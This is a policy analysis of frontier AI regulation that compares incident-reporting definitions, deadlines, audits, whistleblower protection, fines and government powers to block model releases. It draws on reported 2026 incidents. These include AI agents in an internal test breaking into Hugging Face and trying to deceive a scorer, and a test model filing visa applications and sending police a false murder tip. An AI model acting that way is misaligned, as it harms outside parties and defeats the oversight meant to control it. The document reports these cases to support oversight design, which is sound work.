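| RAISE Act and SB 315 | As for SB 53, and neither law was in force |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No |
| EU: disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not. A site for sharing models is not an obvious example, and the disruption was not irreversible |
| EU: breach of fundamental rights law | Possibly, if the agents obtained personal data |
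| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable. It depends on how the law treats stolen data and the cost of repairs |

California's deception test comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require an injury. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because the agents tried to fool a scorer during a test of hacking ability that was not designed to elicit deception. But the state would have to decide that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the statute gives no way to measure that. The duty also covers only frontier models, and OpenAI's internal research model may or may not have used enough compute to qualify.

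State officials could therefore reasonably conclude that the break-in fell below the threshold, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that they did. The main obstacle to requiring a report was the lack of severe harm. SB 53 does not exempt a frontier model just because its developer has not released it, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use. A model still in training is less clearly covered, since the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

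OpenAI had more reason to notify the EU. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers the break-in, but they point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has also signed the EU Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient, so even a company that decides to report may not know how much to include.

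### Including near misses

California's legislature had already passed a broader definition in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". It also covered stolen weights, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have kept the original. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

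OpenAI has also proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor these models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The duty to monitor is valuable because, without one, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery rewards a company for not looking for incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

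The definition clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" brings in near misses, but it is still narrow. Anthropic's test model submitted visa applications through a public form, so it probably didn't bypass any security controls. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The tip could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, but the model didn't need to break into anything to send it.

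A definition can also be too broad. Almost any mistake by an AI model could have caused harm in some imaginable circumstances, so "could have caused harm" needs further limits. Aviation law partly avoids this problem by listing specific incidents, so operators don't have to estimate how bad one might have become. American aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of accidents and of certain listed incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

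A frontier AI law could similarly require a report whenever:

- an agent logs in to, changes, exploits or submits something to an outside system that its developer did not authorise it to use;
- a person or model gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights;
- a model disables or deceives a safety control, and only luck or an outsider prevents harm.

This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications, the false tip and a theft of weights. It would not cover an agent that merely opened the wrong web page, or an escape attempt that the test environment stopped as planned. Failed attempts still matter when there are many, but a regulator can learn most of what it needs from regular counts of them.

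The definition also has to cover incidents that happen before release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. But the mandatory regime it proposes begins only after deployment, so it would not have covered most of the 2026 incidents.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

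| Regime | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
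| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
| White House statement | "Immediately" | Not specified |

The Code gives a developer longer to report a death than a disrupted power grid, presumably because officials may still be able to limit the disruption. That is a sensible way to set deadlines. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report after 15 days would have been too late to help stop it, and one after 72 hours would have been barely in time. A developer should warn the organisation under attack as soon as it can identify the target, and within 24 hours at most.

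These deadlines would have made a difference in other cases if the definitions had covered them. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI told the government about the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal a month after discovering it, which is longer than any of the fixed deadlines. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September, according to the White House, and told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. If "late September" means the 21st or after, the delay was between 8 and 17 days. A report made that late would have missed New York's deadline but might have met California's.

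OpenAI has apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A law can prevent such delays by requiring a short report first and a full one later. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, explicitly allow an incomplete first report, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

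The reporting period should start when any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable event has happened. If it started only once the developer was certain of the cause, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline.

### A demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, issued a statement about Anthropic's incidents. Curi and colleagues published it in full. It says that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process is "not optional". It also calls on them to repair any damage and cooperate with law enforcement.

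This goes further than California's law in one respect, because the task force told Anthropic to be open with the organisations affected and with the public. But a company trying to comply would not know what to report, because "incidents involving their models" could mean anything from a major cyberattack to a wrong answer about the weather. The statement gives no deadline in hours and names no office to receive reports. Anthropic contacted the State Department on Thursday and the task force on Friday, and the statement does not make clear whether contacting the State Department alone would have been enough.

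The statement sets no penalty either. It says "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated", and it refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, which Trump has called "morally binding". Companies that want federal contracts or fear export controls may obey anyway, but they would do so because of the government's general power over them. If a company did not comply, a court would struggle to find a specific duty it had broken.

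The task force then began to fill some of the gaps. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published their voluntary advice on incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

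An October statement had called incident reporting compulsory, but by mid-November the task force had changed its approach and was treating it as voluntary. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a recommendation that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report critical incidents.

Defining which incidents must be reported can take years, as the United States has found with cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, requires companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Congress set the deadline but left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to define in detail which incidents and companies the law covers. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, and in 2025 it postponed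 the final version until May 2026. Even on that timetable, the main reporting duty would not have taken effect until more than four years after the Act became law.

CISA had a harder task than an AI regulator would, since its draft covered roughly 300,000 organisations and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Still, an AI law should include a definition of reportable incidents that applies from the first day and let a regulator replace it later, because an imperfect list of events would be more useful than four years without one.

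California's law could link the state and federal systems. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but breaks California law if it fails to meet it. The October statement is surely too vague to qualify. But if Michael's system has clear definitions and deadlines, California could enforce it against companies that choose to follow it, without Congress passing anything.

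### How aviation protects candid reports

NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. NASA cannot punish pilots, and a federal rule bars the agency that can, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

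A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out another way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the new violation.

NASA's system is one of several. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. These programmes collect reports of problems too minor for compulsory reporting. Airlines must still report serious accidents to investigators, however much they disclose voluntarily.

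A frontier AI law could copy the conditions more easily than the anonymity. An unnamed pilot could be any one of thousands, but if a summary described an attack by hundreds of agents on a site for sharing AI models, readers would know which developer was responsible. SB 53's annual summaries will have the same problem. Developers therefore benefit more from limits on how officials can use their reports than from having their names removed.

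Pilots also report their own mistakes, whereas a frontier developer is a large company whose lawyers can calculate whether a report would reduce its liability. The law should prevent officials and opponents in court from treating a report as a confession, but it should not excuse the event itself. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission already takes this approach and does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. The public loses very little from this protection, because investigators can still prove what happened from other evidence.

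*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends shielding companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Extending that shield to the harm itself would be riskier, because a developer whose carelessness led to an attack on a hospital's computers could escape the consequences by reporting it. IAPS also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, which would reward reporting without excusing the harm.

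A reasonable safe harbour would reduce or remove regulatory penalties for a near miss if the developer reported it on time, preserved the evidence and fixed the cause. It would not apply to deliberate violations, serious harm or a second failure of the same control, and it would not prevent victims from claiming compensation. The task force's 12-month policy could serve as a trial if agencies adopt conditions like these, but without conditions it would mainly benefit the companies with the worst incidents.

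### What should follow a report

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, each addressing a weakness in current laws or in how companies handled the incidents of 2026.

| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | SB 53 mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test |
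| Require independent investigations of serious events | The EU does not require them, and OpenAI set the scope of the one it allowed |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developers | A victim may see an intrusion without knowing whose agent caused it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators can't examine records that a company has deleted or never kept |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies may fear that a report will be used against them |
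| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | A company can report an incident and leave the cause in place, and its competitors may repeat the mistake |

Tracing agents is probably the hardest part to do well. A developer could give each agent a digital signature that websites can check, but an agent that has escaped its controls may stop using it. Recording all outgoing traffic at a gateway that agents can't alter is more dependable. A victim could then send the regulator the time and network address of an attack, and each developer would have to search its records within, say, 24 hours. This fails if the agent leaves through a route the developer doesn't monitor, or runs on stolen weights.

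The duty to preserve data should start automatically when the developer learns of an incident. It should cover the agents' messages and written reasoning, their instructions and tools, network logs, the exact model version, and any changes staff made in response. A developer that normally deletes transcripts after 30 days would have to suspend deletion at once. Keeping everything forever would be expensive and bad for users' privacy, so the duty also needs an end date, such as five years after the regulator closes the case.

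Independent investigations make sense only for the most serious events, because there are not enough qualified investigators for the rest. But the regulator should decide which events those are and what questions to investigate. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, which is what other developers would most need to know. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses that actionable information must reach the right people in time. When someone discovers a new way out of a test environment, those people include the security teams at competing companies, who may need a warning long before the investigation is finished.

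### Sorting 30,000 reports

A broad definition of what must be reported can overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. Singer and colleagues consider the sorting of incident information one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

If developers submitted 30,000 reports and analysts spent 30 minutes on each, the work would take 15,000 hours, or 7.5 analyst-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Screening each report for one minute first would take 500 hours. If 2% passed the screen, reading those 600 reports for 30 minutes each would take another 300 hours, for a total of 800.

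The screen saves time but may miss serious reports. Suppose 100 of the 30,000 reports describe something serious and the screen catches 90 of them. The other ten are among the 29,400 rejected reports. Analysts could spend another 300 hours checking a random 600 of those, but they would have only a 19% chance of finding even one of the ten. If the screen had missed 50 serious reports, the same check would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks can therefore expose a very bad screen, but they are unlikely to show that a fairly good one still misses important cases.

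The screen should follow some fixed rules as well as judgement. Any report that involves an outside victim, access to model weights or an attack still in progress should go straight to an analyst. Related events should go into one report. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and if OpenAI had filed a separate report on each, the reports would have taken 350 hours to read.

Most of the 30,000 need not be individual reports at all:

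| Event | What the developer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the company, or an attack still in progress | An individual report, and a warning to those affected | 24 hours |
| An unauthorised action or access to weights, with no known harm | An individual report | 72 hours |
| An attempt that the planned controls stopped | Counts by type, with the number of runs | Every three months |

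This leaves the developer to sort events first, and it has an obvious reason to put embarrassing ones in the last row. The regulator should therefore be able to pick entries from the quarterly counts and demand the records behind them. It should also set the categories, which companies now choose for themselves. In September, for instance, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

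### What the reports should contain

SB 53 requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An engineer could complete this in ten minutes, which helps in an emergency. But the developer doesn't have to say who has been affected or whether the incident is over, and if it learns more later, it may amend the report but isn't required to. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

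A minimal pair of reports could look like this, with the first due by the deadlines above and the second 30 days later:

| Subject | Initial report | Follow-up report |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The developer and someone available day and night | The executive responsible for the repairs |
| Time | When the event began, when anyone first noticed it, and whether it is still going on | A full timeline, including earlier warning signs |
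| Model | The version, its stage of development, and any safeguards that were off | The number of agents and runs, with their tools and permissions |
| Event | What happened, with confirmed facts separate from suspicions | The causes, including any in training, and the controls that failed |
| Effects | Who is affected, whether they know, and any known harm | The total harm, and what prevented it from being worse |
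| Evidence | Which records the developer has preserved | An index of the records, with any gaps explained |
| Response | What the developer has done to stop the event | Each repair, its completion date and the result of testing it |

The initial report should fit on a page, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer to any question except who is sending it. If the law punished honest mistakes in the first report, lawyers would delay it until they had checked every word. The follow-up should openly correct any mistakes in the first report. If the investigation is unfinished after 30 days, the developer should send what it has and give a date for the rest.

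A workable clause on incident reporting must state:

- which events are reportable, including near misses, unauthorised access to weights, and events in training, evaluation and internal use;
- when the clock starts, and the deadline for each level of urgency;
- which office receives reports at any hour, and when the developer must warn those affected;
- what the initial and follow-up reports must contain;
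- which events the developer may report only as counts, in which categories, and how the regulator can check them;
- which data the developer must preserve, and for how long;
- how officials may use a report, and which penalties a prompt and complete report can reduce;
- who decides whether to order an independent investigation, and how other developers learn of its findings;
- which definition applies until the regulator issues a better one.

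## Checking the evidence and acting on it

A developer can file every test result, security record and incident report on time without making the public any safer if the contents are wrong or nobody has to act on them. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that governing frontier AI takes standards for what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for developers to meet those standards, and evidence that they do. This list offers a simple way to see which part is missing.

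California's SB 53 mainly supplies evidence. Each large developer writes its own standard and faces a fine of at most $1m per violation for breaking it. By contrast, under its approach since June 2026, the US government can keep a model off the market, which is a very strong incentive, but it hasn't published the standard that a model must meet.

### Who can check a developer's claims

| Checker | Access needed | Who pays | How independence fails |
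|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Unredacted reports, records on demand, power to question staff | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Staff rely on the companies for expertise and may hope to work there |
| Government tester | The model before release, including a version without safeguards | Taxpayers | Access depends on goodwill, or the government is also a customer |
| Private auditor | Internal documents, staff, models and security systems | The developer, or a common fund | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again |
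| Resident examiner | Daily access to offices, systems and engineers | Taxpayers, or a levy | The examiner starts to think like a colleague |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job already provides | Nobody, unless the law offers a reward | The employer can retaliate, or the employee has a private grievance |

Outside assessments vary widely in depth. Brundage describes a range from tests that use only the public product to full audits of training data and internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for assessments based on deep, secure access to non-public information. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in falls between the two ends of Brundage's range, since the investigators read the agents' private reasoning but could not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

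What an auditor is asked to check matters as much as what the auditor can access. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law, would have large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, including whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that such an audit doesn't check whether the company's public reports are complete or its redactions justified. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

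Under Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework (2026), an independent evaluator would answer a better question, namely whether it disagrees with a company about the level of risk. The evaluator would receive the company's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions, and would then publish its review. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about how the company behaved during the review.

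A legislature must also choose between private and government assessors. Khan observes that governments usually license private assessors when they have too many products to examine themselves, as the US government does for the cloud services it buys. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could do the work themselves, probably sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. ARI, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, similarly concludes that the government must start by doing the checking because no independent private market exists yet. ARI says the government can hand over some of the checking later, as long as it keeps the power to step in.

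This is convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, some of which require secret knowledge about weapons. It is less convincing for routine security audits, which established firms already do for other industries.

The White House and OpenAI also disagree over which part of government should test models. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian body, to do it. The NSA knows far more about serious attackers, but it is an intelligence agency that rarely publishes results and has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. A civilian tester that borrows NSA staff would be better placed to inform the public. Khan warns that this would require security clearances and channels for sharing secrets that do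 not yet exist in usable form.

A government that uses AI is not a neutral judge of it either. The definition of catastrophic risk in the July text of a U.S. House of Representatives bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

### Keeping the checkers independent

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Suppose five firms are qualified to review a risk report, and each has a 60% chance of objecting to it. If their judgements are independent and the developer can learn all five firms' views before hiring one, it has a 92% chance of finding one that won't object. If the government assigns a firm at random, that chance falls to 40%.

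Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, at least in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and requiring them to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a developer. These are good ideas, and random assignment and pooled funding together would solve most of the problem. But random assignment only works if there are several good evaluators to choose from.

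Funding CAISI should be easier than staffing it. Khan estimates that a House bill drafted by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies about $100m a year for the agency, or $20m for each of five developers. A 0.1% levy on a single developer with $68bn in revenue would raise $68m. But the agency must hire people whom the developers can pay much more, and most of the relevant experience is at those companies.

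*Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, illustrates how few people understand frontier models. One person who worked on it with Singer and colleagues is now at the California office that receives incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI. They moved after finishing the work, and their moves are no evidence of bias. But a rule that barred everyone with industry connections would leave a government with very few people who have this expertise. It would do better to let them in, exclude them from cases involving a recent employer, and make them wait before returning to industry.

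Companies can influence the outcome without influencing any individual. OpenAI proposes that CAISI write the methods for measuring AI self-improvement in cooperation with developers, using the developers' measurements. Khan thinks whoever defines these benchmarks will have more lasting power than whoever drafts the statute. The public body can't avoid relying on companies' technical help here, so it should publish the methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decision itself.

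### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations further.

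The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

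The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. Either way, employees need to know what they may say before they speak to an outside investigator. SB 53 protects staff who take serious concerns to the attorney general, but it is less clear that it covers ordinary conversations with a private evaluator. A law that requires audits should protect anything an employee tells the auditor about the matter under review, and should require the auditor to keep trade secrets confidential. A company could still discipline an employee who passed the same secrets to a competitor.

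Brundage explains that this protection also provides evidence, because if employees can safely report serious violations, their silence suggests that there are none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious violation. Hearing nothing from employees lowers that chance to about 15% if they would report a violation 30% of the time, and to about 2% if they would report it 90% of the time. Dismissals that frighten employees out of reporting therefore weaken outsiders' confidence in the company, even if it has nothing to hide.

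Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, because American financial law already provides templates. The law could require an employer to prove that it would have fired a whistleblower anyway, which seems fair when only the employer has the full records. Anthropic would also ban contracts that stop staff from reporting, and require anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors.

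Brundage also mentions paying whistleblowers, which has worked in finance. A reward of 10% of the fine would be at most $100,000 for one violation of SB 53, which is unlikely to persuade someone to risk a career at a frontier developer.

### What a bad result should trigger

The sharpest disagreement is over what the government may do when the evidence shows that a model is dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress in December 2026 would allow the government to block such a model. The two leading companies' proposals differ on the same point.

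| Law or proposal | Who checks | What a bad result can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | State officials, mostly from the developer's own reports | Whatever the developer promised in its framework |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release; a private auditor every year | Publication and recommendations, but the developer may still release |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, possibly the government later | Options include fines, a ban on new releases and limits on models already in use |
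| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess the models' capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

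This would still be a real improvement on SB 53, because an outsider would test the model and the public would learn of any serious disagreement. It also avoids giving one official the power to keep a lawful product from the public, which Khan treats as a legitimate aim. But the blueprint relies on embarrassment before a disaster and liability afterwards, and neither can undo the release of a biological weapon.

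The deadline makes the problem worse. Suppose CAISI can examine three models at once, and each examination takes the full 20 working days the law allows. If five developers submit models in the same week, two can go on sale without a finished evaluation. A developer with a troubling model could wait for a busy week to submit it. Khan suggests a limited extension in place of automatic permission. In this example, another 20 working days would be enough to evaluate both remaining models.

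OpenAI has an interest in this design because it sells the models that a failed evaluation might otherwise stop. It also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. But the blueprint also accepts compulsory testing and annual audits, and opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm. In its follow-up on cyber defence, the company says governments should strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

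Anthropic's framework says that the government should ultimately have the power to block or reverse a release. It sets out possible versions of that power and accepts that a government could start with something lighter. This is more tentative than the common description of the framework as giving the government that power. It is also more tentative than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the framework and refers to "authority to block or deter dangerous deployments".

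In the main version, an agency could act on four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

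The first three concern the quality of the evidence, so the agency could stop a release without judging the model itself. This is the most useful idea in either company's proposal, because it gives a developer a strong reason to find a good evaluator and cooperate fully. A poor evaluation would prevent the developer from releasing its model.

The fourth is harder to apply, because the framework does not say how large a "significant" risk is. It also depends heavily on the evaluator. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, so if the developer and the evaluator both called a model safe, officials could not act even if they had strong evidence that it was unsafe. This would matter less if a government body did the evaluation, which Anthropic hopes will eventually be possible. Another safeguard would require the agency to go to court for most remedies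 but allow temporary orders in emergencies.

Anthropic has interests here too. Its reputation for caution helps sell its products, and strict rules may be harder for its competitors to meet. But it also proposes penalties that grow with a company's global revenue, which would expose Anthropic itself to very large fines.

Critics of disclosure want the government to decide what is safe enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups demanded binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. ARI's August proposal (2026) would hold every developer's safety framework to federal minimum standards, so a developer could no longer comply by promising very little. But somebody must write those standards, and for some risks nobody knows how to measure whether a company has met them.

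*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal for resident examiners, tries to fill this gap. It names no sponsor, so readers cannot weigh its author's interests as they can with the company proposals. The framework would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It bases this scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

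With a hazard scale, a developer would know in advance what a bad result means. For example, a model that can take over a hardened company network might automatically need stronger protection for its weights and closer checks on who uses it. Six months is probably enough for a first version covering hacking, where tests are fairly advanced, but not for loss of control. The proposal would give examiners full access to facilities and models and have them "address" national security risks, but it doesn't clearly give them the power to forbid anything, including a release.

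The case for some power to block a release seems strong. A government that has compelled a company to produce evidence of serious danger should be able to stop the release without waiting for somebody to sue. The power should be narrow, with published grounds, a short time limit and a quick appeal, because the tests will sometimes be wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with great skill, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of a power to obtain models and the lack of a "power to stop".

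### Blocking models without published rules

The US government has shown that it can stop a release without a frontier AI law. In June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable that in practice forced the company to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument about the testing framework that followed, calling it voluntary "in name only". Companies that have seen the government withdraw a competitor's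 models have a strong incentive to take part.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked for its release. In November, the news site The Information found that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

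The June order's one real advantage was speed, since a court case or a new statute would have taken months or years. But export controls concern who gets access to a technology, and an American criminal can misuse a hacking model as easily as a foreign one. They also do little about a model that a company uses only internally. Because the government published no test that Anthropic had to pass, other developers could not learn from the case what to fix, and outsiders could not tell whether officials were treating companies equally.

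Secret criteria also make the evidence that the other duties produce less useful. A developer can't design its tests around a standard it has not seen, and a court can't easily decide whether an official applied that standard correctly. Some details, such as the exact biological tasks in a test, should stay secret. But the grounds for blocking a model, the official who decides and the steps for lifting the block can all be public without helping an attacker.

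Members of Congress have proposed writing the power into law. The House "Kill Switch" bill of July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). In September, senators considered a "duty of care" that would have required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking those steps. Hashim and colleagues observe that, of the three bills now under consideration, MONITOR comes closest to turning the current practice into an open licensing system.

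### Fines, detection and candour

A power to block doesn't stop a company from hiding the evidence, so the law also needs penalties large enough to deter that. SB 53's penalties are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web reported when these powers took effect in August.

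Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $68bn and a 20% chance that the authorities will detect a violation.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | $0.2m |
| EU AI Act | $2.04bn | $0.41bn |

The developer would earn back SB 53's expected fine in about a minute and a half. Suppose honest testing would delay a model by a month and cost $300m in profit. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests in California, where it would take about 1,500 separate violations for the expected fine to match the gain. In Europe, it would only just have a financial reason to run them. If the chance of detection fell to 10%, the expected EU fine would drop to $204m and skipping the tests would be profitable. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine, which regulators may rarely impose.

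Companies also care about their reputation, their staff and lawsuits, so SB 53 is not quite as weak as this suggests. Brundage wants fines to be only one of several incentives. Insurers could charge careful developers less, investors could demand audits before making large loans, and governments could refuse to buy unsafe models. OpenAI's blueprint includes a version of the last idea, which would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A company that wants government contracts could easily lose more from such a ban than from a $1m fine.

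Larger fines also give a company more to lose by admitting a mistake. If the developer in the example discovers its own violation and reports it, it pays $2.04bn for certain, whereas its expected fine for hiding the violation is $0.41bn. Raising the fine doesn't help, because both figures rise together.

If a company has a 20% chance of being caught, it can expect reporting a violation to cost less than hiding it only if reporting cuts the penalty by more than 80%. With a 60% chance, a cut of just over 40% is enough. Audits, protected whistleblowers and reliable logs raise the chance of detection, so a government can offer smaller reductions to companies that confess. For the same reason, a safe harbour works badly when officials have little chance of finding violations on their own.

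The calculation covers only money, and a legislature may reasonably refuse an 80% discount to a company whose carelessness hurt people. It could instead set a much higher maximum penalty for deliberate concealment than for the original mistake. Anthropic proposes a separate ban on intentionally false or misleading safety statements, and penalties that increase with repeated violations, both of which would help distinguish an honest mistake from a cover-up.

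Private lawsuits and ordinary state claims can add to the pressure on developers. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. State officials had already said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, so a developer can evidently be sued over an incident it had no duty to report. The case could also reveal internal documents about training and earlier warnings that METR's investigation did not cover. It will probably take a long time, and the court will have very few agreed standards for deciding what safeguards were reasonable in July 2026.

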